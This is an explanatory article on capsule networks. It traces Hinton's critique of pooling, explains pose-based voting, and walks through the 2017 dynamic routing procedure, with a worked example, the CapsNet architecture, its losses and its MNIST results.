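# Dynamic routing and EM routing in capsule networks: how they work and what they buy

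## Pooling, pose and capsules before 2017

Capsule networks are a family of neural networks for recognizing objects in images. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and later also at Google, developed them with various colleagues as an alternative to the convolutional networks that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. A unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, roughly how strongly some feature is present. A capsule is a group of neurons whose joint output describes one entity, such as a nose or a handwritten digit. Part of that output is the activation, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the entity is present. The rest is the pose, a set of numbers meant to give the entity's position, orientation, size and similar properties.

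Capsules are arranged in layers, with lower capsules representing parts and higher capsules representing wholes. An iterative procedure called routing by agreement determines which higher capsule each lower capsule sends its output to. Hinton's group published one such procedure in 2017 and another in 2018, and researchers have since disagreed about what the routing contributes. The procedures are hard to understand without knowing the criticism of convolutional networks that led to them, which was mostly about pooling.

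### What pooling keeps and what it throws away

A grayscale image is a grid of numbers. Connecting every pixel to every unit is expensive: Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts a billion weights for a 1000 × 1000 image and a mere 1,000 units. A convolutional layer slides one small grid of learned weights, the kernel, across the image instead. At each stop it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. The teaching site 1Cademy has a worked example with a 3 × 3 patch and a 2 × 2 kernel:

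$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1&2\\3&4&5\\6&7&8\end{bmatrix} \ast \begin{bmatrix}0&1\\2&3\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix}19&25\\37&43\end{bmatrix}$$

The top-left output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The kernel applies the same four weights at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. The grid of outputs is called a feature map.

Max-pooling then shrinks the feature map. It has no weights. It slides a window over the map and passes on only the largest number in each window, so that a block holding 0, 1, 3 and 4 becomes a single 4. Usually the window moves by its own width, and a 2 × 2 window halves the map in each direction. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* runs a small test of what this does to position. Take a 4 × 4 map that is zero everywhere except for a single 1 in the second row, and move the 1 rightward a column at a time:

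| Column of the 1 | Pooled map, top row | Pooled map, bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| second | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| third | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The output does not change when the 1 moves from the first column to the second, but it does when the 1 reaches the third column and enters the next block. The pooled map records the feature at full strength but not which of the four cells it was in. After three rounds of pooling, each number covers an 8 × 8 block, so the feature could have been in any of 64 positions.

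Losing position through pooling is often harmless when the task is to name an object, and can even be useful, since a camera wobble of one pixel should not change the answer. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011), in *Transforming Auto-encoders*, objected that pooling ruins any task that depends on the exact arrangement of large parts. Telling one person's face from another's requires knowing the precise position of the nose relative to the mouth, and several stages of pooling discard that information. Hinton's lecture slides *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* (2013) declared convolutional networks "doomed". They repeat the point about noses and mouths and add that such networks cannot extend what they have learned about geometry to radically new viewpoints. In answers to readers' questions collected in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014), Hinton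 called pooling "a big mistake" and its success "a disaster".

The complaint about lost position applies less to later networks. Many of them shrink their feature maps with learned convolutions that move two pixels at a time, and pool only once, by averaging at the very end. Hinton also concedes in his slides that overlapping the pools helps a bit. The complaint about new viewpoints does not depend on pooling, and it is the one that capsules most needed to resolve.

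### Invariance and equivariance

Two words carry much of the argument. Let x be an image, T a transformation of it such as a shift or a rotation, and f whatever a network computes from it. The output is *invariant* to T if transforming the image makes no difference:

$$f(Tx) = f(x)$$

It is *equivariant* if the output changes in a correspondingly predictable way:

$$f(Tx) = T'f(x)$$

Here T′ is a transformation of the output that depends on T but not on the image, and it can differ from T. In the pooling test above, moving the 1 by two pixels always moves the pooled response by one cell, so when T is a two-pixel shift, T′ is a one-cell shift. A one-pixel shift has no T′, because the pooled response sometimes moves and sometimes stays. Local pooling therefore tolerates small shifts but is not strictly invariant to them.

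Convolution is equivariant to shifts, except near the image's borders. Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, states as a theorem that any shift-equivariant linear map between feature maps must be a convolution. But this guarantee covers only shifts. An ordinary convolutional layer offers no T′ for rotation, enlargement or changes in viewpoint.

An object's label should be invariant to viewpoint, since an upside-down cat is still a cat. Hinton argues that people drew the wrong lesson from this and tried to make the neural activities inside the network invariant too. He proposes that the activities should change with viewpoint, while the weights should hold the fixed knowledge of what a face looks like. When a capsule works as intended, its activation stays constant as the entity moves within the range the capsule covers, while its pose changes with the entity. Formal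 tests of whether trained capsule networks behave this way came later.

### Pose, and why agreement counts as evidence

Changing the viewpoint changes pixel values in complicated ways. If one photograph shows a car on the left and another shows it on the right, averaging the photographs produces a double exposure, while averaging the car's two positions gives a valid position halfway between. The images of one rigid object form a strongly curved surface in the space of pixel values, and a network that learns from pixels has to be trained on many points on that surface before it can fill in the rest.

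Computer graphics works in the other direction, from objects to pixels, and keeps viewpoint simple by storing it in matrices. In two dimensions, an entity at position (x, y), turned by an angle θ and scaled by s, has the pose matrix

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}s\cos\theta & -s\sin\theta & x\\ s\sin\theta & s\cos\theta & y\\ 0&0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

A pose in three dimensions is represented by a 4 × 4 matrix. Any change of viewpoint multiplies every pose in the scene on the left by the same matrix V, so viewpoint changes act linearly on poses.

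The relation of a part to its whole does not depend on viewpoint, so a fixed matrix $T_{AC}$ can relate mouths to faces. If a mouth has pose $T_A$, the product $T_A T_{AC}$ predicts the face's pose. In capsule networks, the fixed matrix is learned and called the *transformation matrix*, and the prediction is called a *vote*.

Suppose a face's origin lies between the eyes, four units above the mouth and two above the nose. An upright mouth at (5, 3) votes for a face at (5, 7), and so does an upright nose at (5, 5). Rotating the picture a quarter-turn counterclockwise about (0, 0) moves the mouth to (−3, 5) and turns "four units above" into four units to the left, so the mouth votes for (−7, 5). The nose moves to (−5, 5) and also votes for (−7, 5). The votes still agree, with the same weights, because if $T_A T_{AC} = T_B T_{BC}$, then $V T_A T_{AC} = V T_B T_{BC}$ for any V. If the nose had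 been at (8, 5) in the first picture, to the right of its place above the mouth, it would have voted for (8, 7), and the disagreement would have shown that these parts do not make a face.

Agreement between votes is informative because a pose contains many numbers, which are unlikely to all match by chance. *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) describes the method as high-dimensional coincidence filtering. Roughly, if a pose has six numbers, each equally likely to fall in any of ten intervals, votes from two unrelated parts match on all six with probability one in a million. But a thousand parts make about 500,000 pairs, so an accidental pair would turn up about once every two images. An accidental trio would turn up about once in 6,000 images. The more votes a cluster contains, the less likely it is to be accidental.

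This calculation overstates the method's strength because it assumes that the six numbers are spread out and independent. In real photographs, most objects are upright and near the middle of the frame. If every part votes for an upright face whatever the image, agreement on orientation is not evidence that a face is present. The argument also assumes that objects are rigid and that lower capsules extract poses correctly from the pixels. In his slides, Hinton calls this extraction "a big problem" and says it has to be very non-linear.

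Later tests of these ideas rely on five image datasets, including MNIST, affNIST and MultiMNIST. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 × 28 pixels. Each affNIST image is an MNIST digit under a small random affine transformation, some combination of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing, so the dataset can test networks trained only on upright digits. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, built MultiMNIST by overlaying pairs of digits from different classes so that their bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average. It has 60 million training images and 10 million test images.

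Of the five datasets, smallNORB is the most relevant to the geometric argument. It contains stereo pairs of grayscale images of fifty green-painted toys in five classes (airplanes, cars, trucks, humans, animals). Each toy is shown from 18 compass directions and 9 elevations under 6 lightings. Half the toys are used for training and the other half for testing, with 24,300 pairs in each set. CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It is the least controlled of the five, with real backgrounds and no record of viewpoint.

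### From 1981 to 2011

The idea of voting for a frame of reference predates the term "capsule". In *A Parallel Computation That Assigns Canonical Object-Based Frames of Reference* (1981), Hinton sketched a network for recognizing shapes in unusual orientations. One set of units represented features relative to the retina, another represented features relative to the object, and a third represented possible mappings between the two. Each pairing of a retinal feature with an object feature supports one mapping. If the object is present, the correct pairings all support the same mapping, while the incorrect ones spread their support across different mappings.

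The network starts with many mappings slightly active. A mapping that yields a familiar shape gains support and contributes more to that shape, which strengthens the mapping further. Within a few iterations, the other mappings become inactive. The network already finds agreement by iterating with positive feedback, but this method limits it to one object at a time.

Representing each possible viewpoint with its own unit requires many units. In 1989 Zemel, Mozer and Hinton, in *TRAFFIC*, replaced them with four real numbers per feature (two for position, two that encode scale and angle together) and put the fixed part-whole matrix into the connection weights. Each feature predicted the object's pose, and the network averaged the predictions and treated low variance among them as evidence that the object was present. After training on four views of each of eight star constellations, it did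 as well on two new views of each as on the old ones, though sixteen new views is a small test. Its confidence fell as the experimenters added noise to the features' poses, which shows that it relied on the features' arrangement as well as their presence. However, the network did not separate features that belonged to the object from those that did not. It averaged the predictions of every feature in range, weighted by each feature's own confidence. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they assume there will always be enough good predictions to outweigh the bad ones.

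A decade later, Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh addressed the question of which object each part belongs to in *Learning to Parse Images*. Their model interpreted an image as a parse tree, which in linguistics is a diagram that breaks a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. Here the nodes are objects and parts, and every part has a single parent, because in a picture of opaque things a part belongs to at most one object. The network is fixed, but the tree can use different links from it for each image. For each part, the model computed a probability for every candidate parent, and these probabilities summed to 1.

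They trained the parsing model on single digits (only 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s) and then tested it on 120 images of two different digits printed directly on top of each other. It got 21.7% wrong, while the third author, who took the same test, got 19.2% wrong. The result is striking given the training, but the version they ran left out pose. It could still choose parents. TRAFFIC had poses but could not do this.

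The 2011 paper "Transforming Auto-encoders" introduced capsules under that name and addressed how the lowest level of the hierarchy can learn to extract poses from pixels without pose labels. In the simplest version, the network receives an image and a desired shift (Δx, Δy) and must output the shifted image. Each capsule computes three numbers from the image: an x position, a y position, and the probability p that its entity is present. The network adds Δx and Δy to the positions, and each capsule uses the new positions to generate its contribution to the output, which is scaled by p. Training reduces the difference between the network's output and the correctly shifted image.

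Training doesn't specify which entity each capsule should represent. But the network adds the image's actual shift to each capsule's x and y outputs, so it can produce the correct output only if x and y behave as coordinates. In a network of 30 capsules trained on MNIST digits, the x outputs did shift with the image. To handle rotation, scaling and shearing, Hinton and colleagues had each capsule output a 3 × 3 matrix, which they multiplied by the known transformation. A network of 900 capsules predicted new views of cars from stereo pairs, including car models absent from its training. The evidence is a scatterplot and sample pictures, with no recognition score, and the network did not recognize anything larger than the parts it had found on its own.

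The method also had to be given the transformation. The paper defends this by analogy with eye movements, where the brain knows how far the eye has turned without using vision. It acknowledges that without this information, the method is much weaker and finds only features that change slowly. A capsule also cannot represent two copies of its entity at once, because it has only one set of pose numbers.

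### Which part belongs to which whole

The paper says it is "relatively easy to see" how agreement among the predictions of first-level capsules could reveal larger things, but it does not build a layer that does this. The mouth-and-nose example works because there is one mouth, one nose and one candidate face. In a real image, a short curve might be a mouth, an eyebrow or the rim of a cup, and it votes for all of them. Averaging all the votes, as TRAFFIC did, lets the irrelevant ones blur the good ones. Dropping the irrelevant votes requires a rough estimate of which wholes are present, and that estimate can only come from the votes.

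Hinton still had no efficient way around this in his 2013 slides. For shapes made of five identical ellipses, he suggested trying many assignments of ellipses to parts and keeping whichever reconstructs the image best. The number of possible assignments grows from 120 for five ellipses to about 3.6 million for ten. He added that a feed-forward network might predict the assignment and avoid most of the search. His method for telling several shapes apart works only when each image contains a single example of one shape.

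Sabour and colleagues describe max-pooling as a very primitive form of routing, because it lets a unit ignore every detector in its pool except the most active. Max-pooling selects that detector by strength alone, regardless of whether it fits with anything else in the image. Their 2017 dynamic routing procedure was an attempt to select based on that fit.

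## 2017: the dynamic routing procedure

Judging votes and identifying wholes each depend on the other, so dynamic routing starts from a crude guess and corrects it. Each capsule in the lower of two adjacent layers (a child) first divides its influence equally among all the capsules in the layer above (its possible parents), which gives every parent a rough output. The procedure then shifts each child's influence towards the parents whose output resembles the child's vote, recomputes the outputs, and repeats. Sabour and colleagues presented this as one straightforward way of implementing capsules among many possible ones.

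### From votes to outputs

In the 2011 network, a capsule had a separate number for the probability that its entity was present. A 2017 capsule outputs a single vector that does both jobs. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, is the activation, and its direction is the pose. Let $u_i$ be the output of child $i$. Its vote for parent $j$ is

$$\hat u_{j|i} = W_{ij}\,u_i$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the transformation matrix for that pair. Training sets these matrices, and they stay fixed while routing runs. A child of half the length casts a vote of half the length in the same direction, so an uncertain child has less influence. Votes can be longer than 1, because a matrix can stretch the vector it multiplies.

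Each pair also has a logit $b_{ij}$, a running score for how well the child fits the parent. The logits start at zero for every new image. The paper also allows the starting values to be learned in training, as a prior that one type of child usually belongs to one type of parent, but equal values were sufficient for MNIST.

Each pass has four steps. First, a function called the softmax turns each child's logits into coupling coefficients, the shares of its vote that go to each parent:

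$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all parents $k$, so a child's coupling coefficients are positive and add up to 1. When the logits are equal, the shares are equal too. Next, each parent adds up the votes it receives, weighted by those shares:

$$s_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}$$

This total can have any length, but an activation must lie between 0 and 1. The third step, squashing, shortens the total without turning it:

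$$v_j = \frac{\|s_j\|}{1+\|s_j\|^2}\,s_j$$

The output points in the same direction as $s_j$, and a total of length $z$ gives an output of length $z^2/(1+z^2)$. Totals of length 1/3, 1, 3 and 10 come out with lengths 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The fourth step measures agreement by the scalar product of the vote and the parent's output, and adds it to the logit:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat u_{j|i}\cdot v_j$$

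The scalar product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large and positive when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The next pass begins with a new softmax over the updated logits. After the last pass, the layer outputs the vectors $v_j$.

Sabour and colleagues treat the agreement as if it were a log likelihood. The logit update adds it to a log prior, and the softmax takes the exponential and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1, as in Bayes' rule. The analogy is loose, because doubling the length of a vote doubles its agreement even though its direction fits no better. The logit also adds agreement from the same vote on every pass, while Bayes' rule counts each piece of evidence once. The paper does not derive the procedure from a quantity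 to be minimized, and other researchers later looked for one.

The paper recommends three passes. By the end of training on MNIST, the average change in a logit was 0.007 in the second pass and 0.00001 in the fifth. On CIFAR-10, three passes led to a lower training loss than one. More passes tended to cause overfitting. The MNIST measurement is puzzling because the printed procedure adds the scalar product of the vote and the parent's output to the logit in every pass, so a logit can settle only if the two vectors are nearly perpendicular or one of them is nearly zero. Perhaps increases and decreases cancelled in the average.

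The logit update in the last pass doesn't affect the output, so three passes include two effective corrections and a single pass includes none. A single pass with logits that start at zero is therefore identical to uniform routing, the control condition in which all coupling coefficients stay equal.

### Three children and two parents

Suppose three children vote for two parents, A and B, with votes in two dimensions:

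| | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Child 2 | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Child 3 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

Children 1 and 2 agree about A and contradict each other about B. In the first pass every coupling coefficient is 0.5, so the totals are

$$s_A = 0.5\,(4,2) = (2,1), \qquad s_B = 0.5\,(0,2) = (0,1)$$

Their squared lengths are 5 and 1. Squashing gives A a length of 5/6, or about 0.83, and B a length of 1/2. The outputs are $v_A \approx (0.745, 0.373)$ and $v_B = (0, 0.5)$.

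Child 1's vote for A has a scalar product of 2 × 0.745 = 1.49 with A's output, while its vote for B is perpendicular to B's output and scores 0. Child 2 gets the same two scores. Child 3 scores 2 × 0.373 = 0.745 with A and 2 × 0.5 = 1 with B. The new couplings to A are

$$\frac{e^{1.49}}{e^{1.49}+e^{0}} \approx 0.82 \;\text{ for children 1 and 2}, \qquad \frac{e^{0.745}}{e^{0.745}+e^{1}} \approx 0.44 \;\text{ for child 3}$$

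The rest of each child's share goes to B. In the second pass, A's total is 0.816 × (4, 0) + 0.437 × (0, 2) = (3.26, 0.87), with squared length 11.42, so A's output has length 11.42/12.42 ≈ 0.92. In B's total the first two votes still cancel, leaving 0.563 × (0, 2) = (0, 1.13), with squared length 1.27 and an output of length 1.27/2.27 ≈ 0.56. Adding the new agreements brings the logits for A to 3.27, 3.27 and 1.22, and those for B to 0, 0 and 2.12. The third pass uses the couplings that follow from these:

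| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling of child 1 to A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Coupling of child 2 to A | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Coupling of child 3 to A | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Length of A's output | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Length of B's output | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

A leads in the first pass, before any coupling has changed. Opposing votes cancel when they are added, so a plain sum is longer when the votes agree. This effect is stronger with more children. If 1,152 votes of equal length all point the same way, their sum is about 34 times as long as it typically is when they point in random directions. Routing strengthens a preference that the transformation matrices and the sum have already produced, so a fair test of routing has to compare it with the plain sum.

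B's rise from 0.50 to 0.67 is less intuitive. Routing removes most of the weight on children 1 and 2's votes for B, but those votes cancelled each other anyway, so B loses nothing. B's output comes entirely from child 3's vote, so that vote agrees with the output and routing gives it more weight. A parent's activation can therefore rise without any agreement between different children.

The feedback also cannot correct a bad start. *Routing Towards Discriminative Power of Class Capsules* (2021) identifies two assumptions in the procedure. The first is that every parent is active for good reason. If the wrong parent has the largest scalar product with a vote, the coupling to that parent still grows, which can hold back training. The second is that a child never counts against a parent. This is true of the coupling coefficients, which are always positive, but a vote can still point against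 other votes, as child 2's vote for B does.

### CapsNet

Sabour and colleagues tested the procedure in a small network called CapsNet. Its layers for a 28 × 28 image of a digit are listed below. The weight counts, calculated from the layer sizes, add up to the 8.2 million that the paper reports.

| Layer | Output | Operation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 20 × 20 map with 256 channels | 9 × 9 kernels | 20,992 |
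| Primary capsules | 6 × 6 grid of 32 capsule types, 8 numbers each | 9 × 9 kernels moving two steps at a time, then squashing | 5,308,672 |
| Class capsules | 10 capsules, 16 numbers each | transformation matrices and routing | 1,474,560 |
| Decoder | 784 pixel values | three fully connected layers | 1,411,344 |

The first layer applies ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero. An ordinary convolution then produces the primary capsules, the lowest capsule layer. The network divides the convolution's 256 output channels into groups of eight, which gives 32 capsule types at each position in a 6 × 6 grid, or 1,152 capsules. Each capsule produces ten votes, one per digit class, so there are 11,520 votes of 16 numbers each. Routing runs only between the primary capsules and the class capsules because the first layer outputs single numbers, which have no direction to compare. Routing adds no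 learned weights.

Most of the weights are in the convolution that produces the primary capsules, where the difficult step of turning pixels into poses takes place. Unlike the 2011 network, CapsNet does not receive the image's true shift, so training alone determines what a capsule's eight numbers mean. In their 2022 survey of the field, *Learning with Capsules*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Duarte and colleagues note that capsule designs resemble inverse graphics but do not enforce it, because nothing constrains the learned poses to be interpretable geometric quantities.

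The primary capsules also cover more of the image than the word "part" suggests. Each takes input from a 9 × 9 block of the first layer's map, which corresponds to a 17 × 17 block of pixels. The digit fits in a 20 × 20 box, so a capsule's input can include most of the digit, though the capsule may detect only a short stroke.

The layers differ in how they store position. In the lower layers, the location of the active capsule gives the position, which the paper calls place-coding. Higher capsules cover larger regions, so they have to encode position in their own numbers, which the paper calls rate-coding. Each class capsule covers the entire image, so its 16 numbers must hold all the information about where the digit is. Sabour and colleagues cite this shift as a reason for giving higher capsules more numbers.

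The primary capsules at different grid positions share their convolution kernels, but each has its own ten transformation matrices. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, point out that each matrix learns only from the strokes that appear in its capsule's patch during training, so it may produce a meaningless vote if rotating a test image moves an unfamiliar stroke into that patch. The argument that one fixed matrix handles every viewpoint therefore holds only while the same capsule represents the part.

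### Two losses

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The main one in CapsNet is the margin loss, which the network computes separately for each class $k$ and then adds up:

$$L_k = T_k\,\max(0,\,0.9-\|v_k\|)^2 + 0.5\,(1-T_k)\,\max(0,\,\|v_k\|-0.1)^2$$

$T_k$ is 1 if the image contains a digit of class $k$ and 0 otherwise. A class capsule adds nothing to the loss if its digit is present and its length is above 0.9, or if its digit is absent and its length is below 0.1. Before squashing, these thresholds correspond to totals of length 3 and 1/3. The factor of 0.5 reduces the weight of the absent classes, which would otherwise shrink all the class capsules early in training. Since each class has its own term, the loss also works for images that contain several different digits.

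In the worked example, if A and B are both present, routing lowers the loss from 0.164 after one pass to 0.053 after three, because child 3 belongs to B. If only A is present and child 3 is clutter, routing raises the loss from 0.084 to 0.162. In a real network, training would change the matrices to make such errors rarer, but the procedure still cannot discard a vote, because each child's shares must add up to 1. Sabour and colleagues ran into this problem with the varied backgrounds of CIFAR-10, where adding a "none-of-the-above" option to the softmax helped. They remark that capsules tend to account for everything in an image, and do better when they can model the clutter than when they send it to such a category.

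The margin loss depends only on lengths, so a capsule for the digit 3 could satisfy it by pointing in the same direction for every 3, however slanted or thick. The votes would then agree perfectly but carry no information about pose. The second loss, the reconstruction loss, discourages this. During training, the network sets all the class capsules to zero except the one for the correct digit and passes the resulting 160 numbers to the decoder, which has layers of 512, 1,024 and 784 units and outputs an image. The reconstruction loss is the sum of squared differences between this image and the original, multiplied by 0.0005.

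The reconstruction is class-conditional. The position of the 16 nonzero numbers identifies the digit, so their values can describe how someone wrote it. The reconstruction loss is weighted by 0.0005, so even an image that is completely wrong at every pixel adds only 784 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.39, compared with 0.81 for missing a digit entirely. The longest class capsule gives the predicted digit, so the network doesn't need the decoder to classify a new image.

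### Training through the passes

CapsNet computes the couplings afresh for each image, during both training and testing, rather than learning them as weights. Training still has to work out how a change in a transformation matrix would affect the loss, including its effect through the couplings. Backpropagation, the standard method, applies the chain rule backwards through every operation that led to the output. It can unroll the routing loop, treating the three passes as a fixed sequence of softmaxes, sums, squashings and scalar products, as if each pass were an additional layer.

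Let $g_j$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to parent $j$'s total in the last pass, which indicates how the loss responds to small changes in that total. The gradient for child $i$'s vote for parent $m$ then has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_{m|i}} = c_{im}\,g_m + \sum_{i'}\sum_j \left(g_j\cdot \hat u_{j|i'}\right)\frac{\partial c_{i'j}}{\partial \hat u_{m|i}}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the vote on its parent's total, with the final couplings held fixed. The second is the vote's effect through the couplings. This includes the couplings of other children, because one child's vote changes a parent's output and therefore every other child's agreement with that output. Computing the second term requires the intermediate results of all the passes.

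Gu and Tresp argue that the second term roughly rescales the first, so training can ignore it and treat the couplings as constants. They plotted both versions of the gradient for randomly chosen votes and found them similar. They also trained networks both ways on four datasets, with five random starts each. Treating the couplings as constants lowered accuracy slightly on all four, for example from 99.41% to 99.29% on MNIST and from 74.64% to 74.26% on CIFAR-10. In the worked example, stopped after two passes, the second term raises the gradient of the length of A's output by 39% for the first coordinate of child 1's vote for A, and by 27% for the second coordinate of child 3's vote. The two rescaling factors differ but have the same sign, so the approximation is crude but usable.

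The first term has a different problem, because it multiplies each gradient by a coupling coefficient, which starts at 0.1 when there are ten parents. Ren, Shang and He (2019), in *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules*, found that most coefficients stay near 0.1 or fall lower, and that stacking several routed layers leaves gradients at the front of the network too small for learning. Their derivation leaves out the squashing function, which can shrink gradients further. When a total has length 3, a small change in that length changes the output's length by only 6% as much. Larger transformation matrices could offset some of the shrinkage. Tsai, Srivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Capsules with Inverted Dot-Product Attention Routing*, raise the related concern that routing each pair of layers to completion before starting on the next produces a very deep chain of operations, which may limit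 how many capsule layers a network can have. CapsNet has only one routed layer, so it avoids this issue.

### What takes the place of pooling

CapsNet has no pooling layers. Its primary capsules form a coarser grid than the first layer because their kernels move two steps at a time, and it uses routing to select inputs. Max-pooling discards inputs before the next layer computes anything, whereas routing first lets every child contribute and then uses the parents' outputs to weight each contribution. A faint stroke's weak vote can keep its influence if it agrees with the other votes, and because the vote includes pose, the parent can retain the stroke's position.

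*Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) compares the process to clustering, with each parent as a cluster and its output as the cluster's center. In ordinary clustering, all clusters compete for the same points, but here each child has a different vote for each parent, so every cluster has its own version of the data. The votes of a group of children may be close together for one parent and scattered for another, as they were for children 1 and 2 in the worked example.

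Sabour and colleagues say that routing implements the "explaining away" needed to separate overlapping objects. The term comes from probabilistic reasoning. If a lawn is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that a sprinkler was on. In routing, the parents are the possible explanations for a child. When one parent's output matches the child's vote, the softmax reduces the child's coupling to the others, even if its votes for them stay the same. Child 1's vote for B was (2, 0) throughout, but its coupling to B fell from 0.50 to 0.18 and then to 0.04.

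Their example is an image of an 8 overlapping a 1. The loop of an 8 could also be a 0, but when they ran the decoder on the capsule for 0, it did not draw one. They conclude that the 8 had already accounted for the loop. Explaining away predicts this result, but the margin loss also trains the 0 capsule to stay short whenever the image contains no 0, so this example alone cannot separate the effect of routing from the effect of training.

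Both the parse tree and the pose vectors depend on what Sabour and colleagues call a "very strong representational assumption", that two entities of the same type never occupy the same location. The assumption is needed because each capsule has only one vector. Using a single vector also makes it easy for the network to match properties to objects, since everything in the vector belongs to the same object. Sabour and colleagues motivate the assumption by crowding, the difficulty people have in identifying an object surrounded by similar ones.

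A location is one of 36 grid positions for the primary capsules but the whole image for the class capsules, so CapsNet cannot represent two 7s side by side. If half the children vote (2, 0) for the 7 capsule and the other half vote (0, 2), the output points along (1, 1), which is neither digit's pose. Routing cannot separate the two groups because there is only one 7 capsule. MultiMNIST images always combine digits of different classes, so this problem never arises there.

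### Attention with the competition reversed

Sabour and colleagues describe routing as "a parallel attention mechanism" that lets a capsule attend to some of the capsules below it and ignore others. Attention is also the central operation in transformers. In a transformer, each output has a query vector, and each input has a key vector and a value vector. The scalar product of a query and a key scores how relevant the input is to the output. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. In routing, a parent's current output acts as the query, and a child's vote acts as both key and value.

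The two mechanisms differ in the direction of the softmax. Transformer attention applies it across the inputs, so the inputs compete for a place in each output. Routing applies it across the parents, so the parents compete for each child. Tsai and colleagues named their own procedure "inverted" attention for this reason. Applying both methods to the agreement scores from the first pass of the worked example shows the difference:

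| | Routing, to A | Routing, to B | Attention, to A | Attention, to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.404 | 0.212 |
| Child 2 | 0.816 | 0.184 | 0.404 | 0.212 |
| Child 3 | 0.437 | 0.563 | 0.192 | 0.576 |
| Total | 2.069 | 0.931 | 1 | 1 |

With routing, each row adds up to 1, apart from the totals. A child that gives more weight to one parent must give less to the others, which is how the network encodes the rule that a part belongs to a single whole. The total weight a parent receives can vary, so a parent that attracts many children can produce a longer output than one that attracts few. With attention, each column adds up to 1. Several outputs can each give the same input a weight near 1, and all of them can give an irrelevant input a weight near 0, which routing allows only if the softmax has an extra category. But every output receives the same total weight, even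 when the inputs match its query poorly.

A transformer also computes each query with learned weights and usually applies the softmax once per layer. A parent capsule in CapsNet starts without a query. Its first output comes from equally weighted votes, and later passes refine it. Routing takes far more computation because a child capsule computes a separate vote for every parent, while an input to a transformer's attention provides the same value to every output.

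## 2017: how dynamic routing was tested

A single routing pass leaves all the coupling coefficients equal, so a CapsNet trained with one pass is a control for the effect of routing. Sabour and colleagues reported test errors for this control on MNIST and MultiMNIST. Their other experiments compare CapsNet as a whole with other networks or examine CapsNet alone, so they provide less evidence about routing.

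### Single digits

For MNIST, the researchers altered the training images only by shifting them up to two pixels in each direction. They trained each version of CapsNet three times. The table gives the average error and standard deviation across those runs, and the equivalent number of mistakes on the 10,000 test digits.

| Network | Passes | Reconstruction loss | Error | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
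| Convolutional baseline | none | no | 0.39% | 39 |
| CapsNet | 1 | no | 0.34% ± 0.032 | 34 |
| CapsNet | 3 | no | 0.35% ± 0.036 | 35 |
| CapsNet | 1 | yes | 0.29% ± 0.011 | 29 |
| CapsNet | 3 | yes | 0.25% ± 0.005 | 25 |

Without the reconstruction loss, going from one routing pass to three adds one mistake, which is well within the variation between runs. With it, the two extra passes remove four mistakes. That difference is larger than the variation between runs, so it is probably not due to chance in training. But it is small, and the standard deviations only measure variation between runs, so the improvement might not hold on different test digits.

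The reconstruction loss has a larger effect: it removes five mistakes with one routing pass and ten with three. Sabour and colleagues think it improves routing by forcing the capsules to encode pose. The numbers fit this explanation, but with so few mistakes they would fit others too.

The baseline has three convolutional layers with 5 × 5 kernels and two fully connected layers. The researchers designed it to do as well as possible on MNIST with about as much computation as CapsNet. CapsNet looks compact, with 8.2 million weights to the baseline's 35.4 million, mainly because about 93% of the baseline's weights connect its last feature map to its first fully connected layer. The layer sizes add up to 35.4 million only if that map is still 28 × 28, so the baseline apparently had no pooling, which would have eliminated most of those weights. The comparison therefore does not test routing against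 pooling. The two networks also differ in kernel size, loss function and squashing, and CapsNet misclassifies five fewer test digits than the baseline even with one routing pass and no reconstruction.

MNIST left little room for improvement by 2017. *Batch-normalized Maxout Network in Network* (Chang and Chen, 2015) had already reached 0.24% error with a deeper convolutional network and no shifted copies of the training images. CapsNet's 0.25% was notable mainly because the network was so shallow. In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2017), the machine learning conference that accepted the CapsNet paper, one of the three reviewers called MNIST saturated. The same reviewer asked what would happen if a plain linear layer and a standard non-linearity replaced the routed sum and the squashing, but the published table doesn't include that comparison.

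### Overlapping digits

To make a MultiMNIST image, Sabour and colleagues shifted a digit by up to four pixels in each direction on a 36 × 36 canvas and laid a digit of another class over it. They capped the brightness of each pixel, so crossing bright strokes look no brighter than a single stroke. The 80% average overlap is between the boxes around the digits, and because digits are thin, a much smaller share of their inked pixels coincides. *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (2025), which still tests on digit pairs, measures overlap in inked pixels and goes up to 25%.

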